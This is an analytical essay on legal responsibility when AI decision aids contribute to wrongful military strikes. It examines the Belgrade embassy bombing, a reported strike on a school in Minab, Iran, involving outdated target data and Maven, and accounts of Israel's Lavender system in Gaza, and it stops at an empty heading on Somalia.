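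The "Rendulic rule" is a weaker defence for the commander who bombed the bakery than it sounds. The tribunal had in mind a commander who had considered the relevant factors and possibilities but reached the wrong conclusion. Rendulic had no way to check the Soviet army's plans, but the bakery's lease might have been on file at the town hall. His case was also about whether military necessity justified destroying property, and the tribunal decided it 29 years before Additional Protocol I spelled out the duty to verify targets.

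Later versions of the standard put more weight on the effort to find out. In its 2003 judgment against Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general who besieged Sarajevo, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's circumstances could have expected by making reasonable use of the available information. In a 2018 study of how the standard developed, the lawyers Ian Henderson and Kate Reece regard it as objective but qualified. It is objective because a sincere belief is not enough, and a reasonable commander must have been able to reach the same conclusion. It is qualified because this imaginary commander has military training and experience, and must decide in the real commander's circumstances with the information reasonably available then.

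The answer depends a good deal on how the standard is worded. *Proportionality under Pressure* (Dorsey, 2025) describes it as a good-faith assessment of the information "known" to the commander at the time. Taken literally, this would excuse a commander whenever the aid failed to show something, so an aid that left out more would give the commander a stronger defence. Dorsey can hardly intend that, since the same paper criticises people who treat an aid's errors as harmless because a human will correct them. The British declaration refers to information reasonably available from all sources, and NATO's doctrine to facts that people should reasonably have obtained, so neither limits what a commander ought to have known to what the aid showed.

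AI may also raise the standard. When analysts had to search paper files by hand, a lease in a provincial archive was hardly available in practice. If software can search millions of pages a day, a commander will find it harder to explain why nobody searched for the tenant's name.

### Staff have always left things out

Commanders relied on summaries long before they had software. An intelligence officer reduces 200 pages to two, and the commander doesn't ask to see the rest. If this is lawful, it isn't obvious why a commander should have to answer for what an aid leaves out when it does the same job. An article in *JUSTICE*, the magazine of an association of Jewish lawyers, similarly holds that AI tools don't change the Israeli military's basic principle that only a commander can make the final decision to use force.

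The lawyers Omar Yousef Shehabi and Asaf Lubin accept the premise, but their argument implies that the old practice was never a good model. In the Lieber Institute's *Algorithms of War* (2024), they argue that commanders already understood too little about how intelligence is produced to supervise it properly, and are even less able to challenge an opaque algorithm.

Unlike an aid, a staff officer who prepares the summary is one of "those who plan" an attack and has a personal duty to verify the target. The commander can also ask the officer what is in the other 198 pages. Software has no legal duties, so when it does the summarising, the duty has to fall on whoever chose it, configured it or relied on it, or nobody is responsible for that part of the verification.

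An aid also repeats its mistakes more widely than an analyst does. An analyst who never thinks to check leases will make that mistake in perhaps thirty files, and a colleague may not make it at all, but an aid with no lease records will make it in every file. An aid is easier to test, though, because engineers can run it on the same 500 old cases before and after a change, which nobody can do with an intelligence officer. Both differences suggest that a force should check an aid more thoroughly before first using it than it checks a new officer joining the staff.

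Scharf and Bazzy strongly support the argument's third step, that the aid settles what reaches the screen. They write that, by pre-filtering targets, "such systems shift meaningful discretion away from battlefield commanders" and towards the people who set the logic, thresholds and training data. Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, reject the view that decision aids merely augment human decisions. They draw on reports about Israel's systems to argue that aids can constrain or even exclude human involvement in decisions with legal consequences. But the third step needs some qualification, because a staff with the time and a reason to look elsewhere can still find what the aid missed, as Talbert's hotel footage showed.

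Nobody can inspect everything, and Maven searches more in a month than a commander could read in a lifetime. The law doesn't require commanders to inspect it all. One official body has addressed what the law does require, in a case that involved no AI.

### The Chinese embassy in Belgrade

On 7 May 1999, during its air campaign against Yugoslavia, NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people and injuring about 15. It had meant to hit the headquarters of a Yugoslav agency that bought military supplies. A committee that advised the prosecutor of the ICTY, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, later explained what had gone wrong, relying largely on American accounts.

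An intelligence officer had the agency's street address and three maps, dated 1989, 1996 and 1997. None marked the agency or showed the embassy in its current location. The officer estimated the agency's position with a land-navigation technique that is too imprecise for aiming bombs. Reviewers then compared the coordinates with military and intelligence databases, but none had the embassy in the right place. The committee called this circular, because the reviewers were checking the target sheet against information that a mapping analyst had put into the database.

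Late in the process, an intelligence officer suspected that the building was the wrong one and tried to raise the concern, but it never reached a manager senior enough to stop the strike. According to the American explanation, nobody consulted anyone who might have known what the building was.

So the reviewers could have obtained the information, but it didn't reach the people who decided. The committee concluded that the aircrew bore no responsibility for being given the wrong target. It also thought it inappropriate to try to hold senior leaders criminally responsible when they had been "provided with wrong information by officials of another agency", and it recommended against an investigation. ICTY's *Prosecutor's Report on the Nato Bombing Campaign* (2000) records that the prosecutor, Carla Del Ponte, decided not to open a criminal investigation into any aspect of the campaign.

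On a first reading, the committee's advice seems a strong precedent for a commander whose aid left out the bakery, if "a decision aid" replaces "officials of another agency". But no judge ever tested that advice. The committee worked mainly from public documents and did not speak to anyone who had directed the bombing. When the prosecutor's office put specific questions to NATO, the alliance replied in general terms.

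The conclusion about leaders also concerned only criminal liability. The committee held that an unlawful attack is a crime only if the attacker acted intentionally or recklessly, not merely negligently. Its passage on the embassy contains no finding on whether the United States had done everything feasible to verify the target. The consequences came outside criminal law. The United States apologised and agreed to pay $28 million to the Chinese government and $4.5 million to the families of the dead and to the injured. The CIA dismissed one intelligence officer and reprimanded six senior managers.

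It also matters that the leaders received the wrong information from another agency. A headquarters that has bought its own aid, connected the sources and set the threshold is in a different position.

### The duty to build a system that finds things out

The same ICTY committee gave the argument its best support. Before it discussed any particular attack, it wrote that commanders need "an effective intelligence gathering system" to research possible targets, and must make their forces use the technical means they have to identify them. On this view, the investigators should ask whether the commander knew about the bakery, and also whether the commander's system had a reasonable chance of finding it.

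This answers much of the objection about staff summaries. A commander could always rely on a summary, but only if it came from a staff organised to find out the right things. A decision aid is now part of that organisation, so senior commanders must answer for its sources and thresholds.

Wolf uses the committee's passage to show that verification includes identifying the right building, then extends the duty to the choice of method and features. This extension is a scholar's reading of the treaty, and no court seems to have applied it to software. But if the law requires care in checking one address, it seems that it should also require care in choosing the rule that produced 10,000 addresses.

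The committee described the duty as "high but not absolute" and left commanders and aircrew some discretion over which resources to use and how. It also said that a small number of failures doesn't necessarily make precautions inadequate if they work in a very high percentage of cases. In a hypothetical campaign of 10,000 strikes, a 99% success rate would still mean 100 strikes on the wrong target, but the commander could cite the other 9,900 as evidence that the precautions were adequate.

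That defence requires someone to have counted the failures, and it is weaker when the failures share a cause. If 60 of the 100 wrong strikes came from the same outdated database, the commander had reason to check the database after the first few, and the overall percentage does not excuse the rest.

West (2024), in *Moving toward Best Practices in Accountability and Military Use of AI*, argues that if commanders are to bear legal liability for an AI system, they need predictability, training and discipline. If nobody has told a brigade commander that the property records stop in 2021, the commander can't reasonably be expected to allow for the gap. In that case, the people who knew about it or should have tested for it have more to answer for than the person who approved the strike.

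### Which kinds of responsibility can an unknown omission trigger?

Under Article 91 of the protocol and general international law, states are responsible for what their armed forces do in war. A claimant doesn't normally have to identify one guilty individual. It can be enough to show that the force as a whole failed to do something feasible, even if one office had the bakery's address, another built the target file and neither knew about the other. A state can therefore be responsible for an omission that nobody noticed, if a feasible check would have revealed it.

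If no feasible check would have revealed the mistake, the state has met its duty to verify. Lawyers still disagree about whether an honest and reasonable mistake also excuses attacking a civilian object. Enforcement is a separate problem. China negotiated compensation from the United States, but the families of eleven bakers would probably depend on their own government's willingness to press a claim, or on a voluntary payment.

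A commander's criminal liability is much narrower. The Rome Statute, which governs the International Criminal Court, generally requires intent and knowledge. Scharf and Bazzy note that someone who trusts a faulty aid does intend to strike the target, so they think the issue is whether the reliance was a reasonable mistake of fact. The statute is more lenient, because Article 32 accepts a mistake of fact if it removes the required mental element and doesn't say the mistake has to be reasonable. So a careless commander who truly believed that the warehouse held missile launchers did not intentionally attack a civilian building, even if it was a bakery.

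Where a court accepts recklessness as enough for guilt, as the ICTY committee did, a commander's liability can depend on whether they knew about the aid's blind spot. Suppose an engineer had warned the commander that the aid could not detect any change of tenant since 2021, and the commander approved the strike without a further check. That might be a crime even though the commander didn't know about the bakery, because they knew about the risk. If no one had warned the commander, approving the same strike would probably not be a crime.

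Command responsibility looks more promising, because commanders can be guilty if they "should have known". But Article 28 of the Rome Statute applies to military commanders only when they fail to prevent or punish crimes by forces under their control. If the analyst who confirmed the target also believed the launchers were there, no subordinate has committed a crime for the commander to prevent or punish.

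Scharf and Bazzy propose to close this gap by treating the aid as a "digital subordinate". Commanders would have to make sure it was properly designed and tested, monitor it, and step in when it went wrong. Any punishment would fall on the humans behind it. The proposal is not existing law, and it leaves the original difficulty in place. Scharf and Bazzy accept that software has no intent, and without intent there is no underlying crime, so courts would have to treat a harmful output as though it were one. That comes close to strict liability (guilt without proof of fault), which Scharf and Bazzy reject.

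Their other proposal builds on the case of Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader whom the International Criminal Court convicted in 2014 as an accessory to an attack on the village of Bogoro. Katanga had supplied weapons and support without carrying out the killings himself. Scharf and Bazzy argue that a person who knowingly deploys an aid with known or reasonably foreseeable risks could likewise be an accessory to the crimes of a "digital co-perpetrator". They expect this to remove the temptation to stay ignorant of how a system works, which is a real problem when conviction requires knowledge. But Katanga helped people who meant to commit crimes, whereas an aid that overlooks a lease has no such purpose.

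West sees less need for new doctrine and argues that existing command and state responsibility are sufficient. This is persuasive if the aim is for somebody to answer for the strike, because the state usually can. But an honest mistake will often leave no individual to convict, as happened in the Belgrade case, which involved no AI.

The same requirement of intent or recklessness protects staff officers from prosecution for an honest oversight. In practice they are more likely to lose their jobs, as the CIA officer did. Scharf and Bazzy want designers, whom they call "invisible commanders", to be criminally liable too. Their example is a developer who selects biased training data because of a prejudice about who is likely to be a terrorist. Most designers are much further from the harm. An engineer who built a database connector for a company three years before the war had no particular strike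 in mind. A missing source is more likely to lead to a contract dispute than a criminal trial.

The table summarises how each kind of responsibility depends on what people knew or could have found out.

| Who | No feasible check would have found the omission | A feasible check would have found it, but nobody knew | The person or force knew of the blind spot and went ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| The state | Not for failing to verify; disputed for the attack itself | Yes | Yes |
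| The commander, for the attack | No | Not criminally; negligence is not enough | Possibly, where recklessness is enough |
| The commander, for subordinates | No | Only if a subordinate committed a crime | Only if a subordinate committed a crime |
| Staff and designers | No | Discipline or contract penalties | Discipline; prosecution in serious cases |

All of this assumes that someone can later establish what the aid left out and why. Scharf and Bazzy warn that if a system has changed since the strike, experts may struggle to reconstruct how it worked at the time. A force that updates its aid every week would need to keep the old versions and the data they searched. Without them, neither the commander nor the bakers' families could show whether the aid could have found the lease.

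## What was missing before the strike on the school in Minab?

A strike much like the invented one on the bakery happened on 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran. Two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. It was Saturday morning, the start of the Iranian school week. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), no other American targeting error this century has killed as many children.

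The Pentagon investigated the strike but had not published its findings by late November 2026. Satellite images and relatives' accounts give a fairly full picture of the building and of the people who died there. Nearly everything known about American decisions comes from unnamed officials who spoke to journalists.

### The building and the dead

Satellite images from 2013 show the building inside a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), the most powerful branch of Iran's armed forces. By 2016, the images show a fence between the school and the base, and a separate school entrance, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. The Los Angeles Times reports that the building work ended in 2017 and describes a 2018 image of brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. An image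 from December 2025, less than three months before the strike, showed dozens of people apparently playing in the yard, according to Sofokleous10's *CNN* (2026), a Greek summary of CNN's reporting.

Admiral Cooper of Central Command told Congress in May 2026 that the school was on an "active IRGC cruise missile base", according to the Washington Examiner's *Iran school allegedly hit by US was on active missile site* (2026). A United Nations fact-finding mission found no evidence that anyone used the school itself for military purposes. Both could be true, since the base next door could have been active without the school having any military use. The mission also concluded that the school was the intended point of impact and that no missile had strayed from the base, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. If so, the Americans misidentified the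 building.

Iranian state media reported 168 dead. Some outlets reported 168 children and 14 teachers, or 182 people. In April the prosecutor of Minab lowered the total to 156: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a pharmacy technician and an unborn child. The prosecutor described the earlier figure as 168 dead in all, so the count of 182 probably includes the teachers twice. Airwars (2026), a group that monitors civilian casualties, has identified at least 157 dead by name, 123 of them children aged 13 or under. In March an Iranian-American journalist objected in Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* that only sources tied to the Iranian regime had confirmed any number. Airwars' list of names removes much of that doubt, although many of its sources are Iranian media.

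### How the old record survived

Officers at Central Command worked out the coordinates from outdated data that the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) had supplied, according to people briefed on the investigation who spoke to The New York Times (2026). The Times of Israel's *US may have struck Iranian girls’ school after using outdated data* reports that two people told Reuters much the same. The New York Times and Reuters may have relied on the same people.

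The DIA is responsible for MIDB, a database that dates from the 1980s and often depends on staff typing in updates by hand. It holds the national target lists and the no-strike lists. A non-public version of American targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, still treats MIDB as the authoritative record of foreign military sites. Congress's auditors warned in 2020 that MIDB could not meet current needs. Its more automated successor, MARS, is years behind schedule, so the Pentagon runs both. The most detailed account of MIDB is the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026), which carries reporting by Bloomberg.

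In 2019, according to people familiar with the investigation, an intelligence analyst noticed that the site had changed and noted it in a digital tool. Nobody had linked that tool to MIDB, so the note never reached a commander. Staff reviewed the building several more times over the following years, but no one updated the record. The New York Times had earlier reported that an analyst noticed the apparent school and told one other person.

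The same newspaper reported that targeting staff were also using imagery that nobody had updated for seven years. If that age is right, the imagery dated from early 2019, after the wall went up and the playground markings were visible from space. The staff may therefore have had a picture of a school labelled as a naval facility. A newer picture might not have helped unless somebody looked at it without assuming that the label was correct.

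The blog post *27 Years Later, Still Bombing the Wrong Targets* suggests how such a label could last. It assumes that the whole compound had a single entry in MIDB, with several aim points, including one on what later became the school. Planners would then have copied the entry into a contingency plan for war with Iran and left it there. This is a guess, as the post acknowledges, but it fits the reported facts. When the Iranians built a wall across the compound, such a record would have stayed the same until someone split the entry in two.

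The DIA and the commands have known for years that old entries are a problem. In the mid-2010s, some of the data on Syria were 10 or 20 years old. In 2017, when war with North Korea looked possible, staff took more than a year to update several thousand target records there. At an assumed rate of 3,000 a year, updating 1,000 Iranian targets would have taken four months. *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) relays CNN's account that analysts updated mobile and more threatening targets first and had not finished the fixed sites when the war began. That order was reasonable if the aim was to protect American forces, since launchers, unlike buildings, move. But a building's use can change, and the people inside are then at risk until analysts update its record.

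### Validation, vetting and the no-strike list

The validation board decides whether striking a target would serve the operation's aims and be lawful. Vetting is a separate check of whether the intelligence about the target is accurate. An IRGC naval facility would easily pass validation on the first day of a war with Iran, so a board that trusted the record had little reason to object. Vetting was the check that could have shown the record was wrong.

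Vetting is optional under American doctrine. The joint force commander may start it once the staff have a target list, and officials then review any new imagery and any disagreement about what the target is. A former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg it would be "unthinkable" to skip vetting for the opening day of a campaign. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is still unclear whether the command started the optional vetting, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

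Checking the target against the no-strike list would probably have failed too. That list and the target lists are in the same database, so if the DIA had recorded the building only as part of a base, a search of the no-strike list would not have found it. NATO's reviewers made the same kind of circular check before the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.

Civilian-harm teams might have provided outside information. They help commanders draw up no-strike lists that include schools, and they look for concentrations of civilians near a target (Michigan Public, 2026). Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut these teams by about 90%, and Central Command's went from ten people to one. No civilian-harm team reviewed the Minab site. Officials involved in the investigation told the Los Angeles Times that this was partly because of the cuts and partly because commanders had chosen not to include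 the team in planning. Such reviews had become routine but were never compulsory, and the officials could not say whether one would have revealed a problem.

### The warnings about old data

CNN reported in July 2026 that the system staff used to develop targets carried warnings that some of the intelligence was years old and needed checking again. A senior officer had to approve any such site before it could go on the strike list. Three people familiar with the decisions said that senior commanders approved some of these sites anyway, including the one in Minab. Two of them said the reason was "expediency" in the rush to supply targets (Cohen, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*).

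If these sources are right, the commanders did not know that the building was a school, but they knew that nobody had recently checked what it was and chose to proceed without checking. More scepticism at approval would have been enough to stop the strike, even without new information, because the officer could have kept the site off the list until someone had looked.

The warning was probably weak, though. Much of the intelligence behind the opening targets was reportedly more than ten years old, so the same warning may have appeared on many of the entries in the target list. An officer who sees it on hundreds of entries learns little about any one of them. It isn't known how many entries carried it, or whether the officer who approved the Minab strike saw anything more specific.

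The UN mission went further than CNN's sources, finding in September 2026 reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. It said the United States had acted recklessly, "being aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object". Its report is not legally binding, and the White House and the State Department rejected it. According to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, the mission also said that the Americans had relied on intelligence placing a senior Iranian commander at the site. Accounts from inside the American investigation instead describe an old fixed target that planners took from a list. If the mission is right about this intelligence, somebody had a new reason to attack the building, and the outdated database explains only part of the mistake.

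### Human error or too much trust in software?

Soon after the strike, members of Congress asked whether AI had picked the school. Former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign said it had not, according to Albergotti's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Semafor, 2026). They said the compound was on a list that Central Command had built up over decades, and that human analysts had missed the changes in the images, missed public information about the school, or failed to enter that information. Officials also told The New York Times that new technology was an unlikely cause and spoke of "human error in wartime", a remark quoted in the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*.

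The officials who described the internal investigation to the Los Angeles Times in September gave AI a larger role. Staff had loaded the site into Maven with its old classification, and it appeared among the recommended targets for the first day. Work on the target list took several minutes instead of hours. Some people at Central Command relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. The officials did not know why they expected this. Palantir, which makes the system, replied that it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that no evidence shows its software was to blame.

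These accounts are mostly compatible, because Semafor's sources explain how the record came to be wrong, while the later officials explain why nobody caught the error in 2026. The later officials were also closer to the evidence, since they worked on the investigation. Semafor's article appeared before anyone had reported the 2019 remark or the overridden warnings. But every party has a reason to shift the blame. Palantir benefits from blaming the data, and a staff that failed to check its targets may find it convenient to blame the software or the cuts.

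Even less is known about Claude, Anthropic's language model, which was part of Maven at the time. Albergotti writes that it scanned and summarised documents. Military Times reports that it ranked targets and drafted legal justifications, and according to The Decoder, it suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. None of these accounts covers what it did with the Minab file, if anything. A model summarising that file could have mentioned a school only if the file did, or if someone had connected the model to other sources and asked it to look for contradictions.

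Military Times also cites Pentagon data from 2024 in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Such differences in accuracy matter in other cases, but the Americans had known about this building for years and did not need software to detect it.

Without Maven, the same wrong entry would have been in MIDB, and a planner with a paper list might well have chosen it for the first day. A slower process might have given staff more time to check the entry, or less, because they would have spent hours compiling the list by hand. We can't tell from one strike which is more likely.

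### What the investigation could settle

In March, Central Command appointed a general from outside the command to investigate, who submitted a report in April. The report then stayed with Central Command for months. Cohen reported in July that the military had completed the first two stages of its usual damage assessment within a week but had never ordered the third, in which the DIA reviews all the relevant images and intelligence. One of Cohen's sources said the third stage could have run alongside the general's investigation. A US official disagreed, saying the independent investigation was meant to replace the third stage, and blamed the delay on failures going back years. President Trump said in July that he didn't think there could be a conclusive report.

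Publication could reveal what the approving officer saw on the screen, how long the officer spent on the site, and whether the age warning was attached to this building or to the whole compound, all of which matter for human review generally. No one has published how many old entries the staff caught and removed before the war. Without that number, the strike can't be used to calculate an error rate for Maven, the analysts or the two together. The public evidence supports the narrower conclusion that several people at different times had a chance to find the school.

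| When | What there was to find | What finding it would have needed |
|---|---|---|
| From about 2016 | A fence, a separate entrance and later a playground | An analyst comparing old and new images, with the authority to change MIDB |
| 2019 | The analyst's written remark | A link from the tool to MIDB, or a message to whoever kept the record |
| Later reviews of the building | The same features, and the remark | Access to the remark and a rule that someone must resolve it |
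| Drawing up the strike list | A warning that the data were old | A recent image, an analyst to read it and an officer willing to wait |
| Civilian-harm review | The school among its civilian surroundings | A team with enough people and a place in the planning |
| The last 24 to 48 hours | Differences between old and current images | Both images side by side |

In the procedure Albergotti describes (final row), human reviewers normally look over each target in the last day or two before a strike. If they notice an anomaly, they can ask for computer vision to compare images pixel by pixel. The software best at detecting changes would therefore run only after a person had already spotted one. Reviewers who had no older image had little reason to request this comparison, and it is unclear whether anyone did.

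None of these checks required unusual skill. Wes Bryant, who advised the Pentagon on targeting until 2025, told The Intercept (2026) that the first image and intelligence a targeter receives are "just the start". The officer who approved the strike could have refused an entry with old data or asked for an image from that winter, but probably could not have found the 2019 remark, which was in a separate tool that the officer would have had to know about.

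### Would a search of public sources have found the school?

Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake and that a simple internet search might have prevented it. The school was easy to find for anyone who knew to look. Reuters found a website, social media accounts and an entry in Iranian business listings. Its online presence included dozens of photographs of the children and their activities, according to Newser. A program that searched in Persian for schools in Minab would very probably have found it.

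Matching the school to the target is harder. A listing may give a name and a street but no coordinates, and the school was less than 100 yards from the base. A program that searched only within the target's outline could miss the school if its map pin was badly placed. A program that searched a wide margin around the target would flag every base with a school nearby, and many bases in towns have one. A person or a vision model would then need to check a recent image to see which side of the wall the aim point was on. In Minab, the painted walls and the pitch would have made this clear quickly.

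A public listing is also easy to fake. If Iran learned that the Americans removed any target with a school's name attached, it could register fake schools at its barracks. So when the search finds a school, it is better to have an analyst recheck the images than to remove the target automatically.

Even so, it would have been much more useful to the commanders than a warning about old data. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 600 of 1,000 targets carried that warning but only 20 had a public listing for a school or clinic on or next to them. Rechecking all 600 at half an hour each would take analysts 300 hours, while rechecking the 20 would take ten.

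Nobody seems to have run such a search before the war. Since then, Palantir has added functions to Maven that recheck the intelligence on a target and flag inconsistencies, and these have already caught some anomalies, according to a person familiar with the work. So the claim that AI could have prevented the error is plausible when it comes to finding the school, but weaker when it comes to preventing the strike. If CNN's sources are right, the commanders already had a warning that required a senior officer's decision, and the officer chose to go ahead.

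## How were machine-proposed targets reviewed in Gaza and Somalia?

The Minab strike began with a database entry that people had written. In Gaza, according to Israeli officers, software proposed tens of thousands of people as targets, and staff spent only seconds reviewing many of them. The Israeli military denies this. American forces began using Maven in Somalia in December 2017. Almost nothing is known about how staff there reviewed its detections, but outsiders have counted the civilians killed before and after its introduction.

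### Lavender, the Gospel and "Where's Daddy?"

On 3 April 2024 the independent magazines +972 and Local Call published an investigation by Yuval Abraham, which Transcend Media Service's *‘Lavender’* (2024) reproduces. It relies on six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and worked with AI targeting. They described how the army marked people with Lavender and used "Where's Daddy?" to learn when those people were at home. A third system, the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), marks buildings. According to The Conversation, an earlier +972 investigation had reported that the Gospel generates targets "almost automatically".

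In previous wars, the officers said, the army bombed only senior commanders in their homes. For each commander, an officer had to cross-check the evidence, find his house and establish when he was there. After the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023, the army decided that it could bomb any member of Hamas's military wing at home. It hadn't routinely tracked the junior members, so it didn't know who they were.

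Lavender learned the characteristics of known militants and gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. Four of the officers said that it marked about 37,000 people. One of them, a senior officer called B., said this was the peak and that the number changed whenever staff moved the score threshold. Nobody has published the number of people who were actually attacked.

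About two weeks into the war, staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred names from Lavender and found that 90% were affiliated with Hamas. The army then let officers adopt Lavender's lists without looking at the underlying intelligence. For junior suspects, the officers said, the only remaining identity check was whether the target was male, since the armed groups have no women in their military wings. B., one of the officers, spent about 20 seconds on each target, enough to tell a man's voice from a woman's, and claimed to have "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

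One person spending 20 seconds on each name could review all 37,000 in 206 hours. If each name took an hour, 100 people working eight-hour days would need more than six weeks. But B. handled only "dozens" a day, and even 60 would take 20 minutes at 20 seconds each, so lack of time probably isn't the whole explanation. Another officer's explanation was that a junior militant wasn't worth the manpower.

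If the sample was representative, about 3,700 of the 37,000 names were wrong. The true figure could easily be higher. B. said that on days when the targets ran out, the army attacked people with lower scores, and a sample taken at one threshold is a poor guide to the error rate at a lower one. Staff also checked the sample for affiliation with Hamas, which governed Gaza and employed many civilians. According to a source who worked with the team that trained Lavender, some civil defence workers were labelled as Hamas operatives in the training data. Staff who shared that loose definition would have marked such a worker as a correct result. The sample also came only from names already on the list, so it couldn't show how many fighters Lavender had missed.

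More mistakes could arise between naming a target and bombing his house. B. said that in the most common mistake, a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or a stranger, and the army then bombed that man at home with his family. On several occasions the target had already left the house, and nobody had checked in real time. One officer added about 1,200 names to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. Two sources said that the army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant, though B. recalled the limit dropping to five for a time.

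### The Israeli military's account

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) deny that AI selects targets. In an April 2024 reply to The Guardian, the IDF called Lavender "simply a database" that cross-references intelligence sources, and said it uses no AI system to identify terrorist operatives or to predict whether someone is one.

A longer statement by the IDF (2024), updated in October 2026, describes the required procedure. A trained and authorised analyst must determine that the person or object meets the legal definition of a target. The analyst may start from a suggestion by the Gospel but must independently examine the basis for that suggestion, and a person's presence in Lavender can't be the sole basis for an attack. An authorised intelligence officer then approves the target. Other specialists give legal and operational advice, and a commander weighs the expected military advantage and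 civilian harm of that particular attack before deciding whether to strike.

Most of this describes what the rules require, whereas the officers described what people did. The two accounts overlap more than they seem to. In 2025 the military told The National's *Data-driven deaths* that it had never heard of Lavender putting forward targets that lacked human approval. This is consistent with B.'s account, since B. did give approval, though in 20 seconds.

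The official description of Lavender has also changed. By 2025, the "database" was described as something that "creates a recommendation for who the intelligence officer should look into". In a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University, an Israeli colonel who ran the AI centre of Unit 8200, the army's signals intelligence unit, described software that ranks people by their similarity to known militants, using a threshold that staff set. The colonel stressed that people make the final decisions. The lecture did not name Lavender, so the software may have been another tool. Even so, the lecture is hard to reconcile with the claim that the army uses no AI to predict who is a terrorist.

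| Question | Officers who spoke to +972 | Israeli military |
|---|---|---|
| What does Lavender do? | Scores nearly everyone in Gaza | Organises existing intelligence; recommends whom to examine |
| What makes a junior suspect a target? | A score above the threshold | An analyst's independent finding, approved by an officer |
| What does the reviewer check? | That the target is male | That the target meets the legal definition |
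| How does the army limit civilian deaths? | A fixed number per junior militant | A separate assessment for each strike |
| Who approves the attack? | A person | A person |

Both sides accept that the tools exist, that they process surveillance data on a large scale and that a human gives approval. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) points out that the military doesn't appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets in large numbers. The two sides disagree about what the analyst did before approving a name.

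### How good is the evidence?

All six officers are anonymous. In +972 Magazine's podcast *Uncovering the inner workings of an AI genocide*, Abraham said that a claim based only on testimony needs at least three sources, and often four or five. The account of the male-only check meets that standard more clearly than the 20-second figure does. The text that Transcend Media Service reprinted attributes the timing to a single officer, apparently B., so the best-known figure about human review in Gaza may describe one person's habits.

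The National's investigation of July 2025 also reports a 20-second review, but this may not be independent confirmation. Its only named source for the figure is Nilza Amaral of the London think tank Chatham House, who had "heard" that operators took about that long to double-check that a target was male, and who may well have heard this from the +972 report. The National also reports that the army routinely accepted 80% confidence that a target was legitimate. Its named sources for this are a former British army officer and an American defence contractor, and the article doesn't say that either had worked in an Israeli targeting room. An Israeli officer told the newspaper that it was "fantastical" to suggest that AI was killing lots of innocent people.

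Accounts also differ on how long the short check was in use. One of the six officers, E., said that the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only the first week or two, which would mean it ended at about the time the army approved the automatic use of Lavender's lists. Another officer said that the tracking list grew a few weeks later to include everyone Lavender had marked, and Abraham has since said that checking that the target was a man was the only supervision for many months. Depending on who is right, the short check could have covered a few hundred strikes or many thousands.

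In *The Use of the 'Lavender' in Gaza and the Law of Targeting* (2025), Emelie Andersin, a legal researcher at Leiden University, calls the reporting "highly limited" and hard to verify. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* likewise concludes that outsiders can't fully test the claims without access to the systems, but finds that the evidence points to a preference for speed over accuracy.

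The Washington Post published its own account of Israel's military AI in December 2024. Some scholars take it to mean that the fault lay more with the confidence levels commanders accepted than with the software. That reading fits B.'s story of attacking at lower scores when targets ran short.

### How the law applies to each version

If the IDF's account is accurate, Lavender is a search tool and, legally, it would be much like a staff summary. Analysts would still have to do everything feasible to verify each target. Some may have failed to do so, but an investigator would have to examine the strikes one by one to establish that.

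If the officers are right, the army probably failed in its duty to verify. It knew that roughly one name in ten was wrong, and its analysts had checked targets far better in earlier wars. Waiting would often have made little difference, because someone who sleeps at home can usually be attacked a night later. Israel could reply that it faced tens of thousands of fighters at once and had few analysts to spare, and the law lets a state take such burdens into account. That reply is weaker if reviewers could get through a day's names in 20 minutes.

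The reported limit of 15 or 20 civilian deaths may not be proportionate in every attack, because one junior militant may matter far more than another. A fixed number can work as an upper limit that triggers further review, but the officers described this one as permission. If the army counted civil defence workers as operatives, more careful checking would not have saved them.

If confidence levels were to blame, as one reading of the Post's account suggests, responsibility moves up to whoever set them. That would make an investigation easier, because someone chose the threshold and may have recorded it, whereas few people will remember spending 20 seconds on one name in 2023. But the law of armed conflict sets no percentage. Olivia Flasch, a lawyer who has advised the UN, told The National that killing the suspected mastermind of a terrorist organisation could bring a high military advantage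 even at 80% certainty, but that this doesn't apply to ordinary fighters. She was discussing how much harm to bystanders an attack can justify. Whether 80% is enough to treat the suspect as a fighter depends on how a state interprets the rule of doubt.

A criminal case would be harder under any version of events. An officer who knew that one name in ten was wrong did not know which names were wrong, and a prosecutor alleging recklessness would have to prove that approving the specific name in question was an unjustified risk.

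### Somalia before and after Maven

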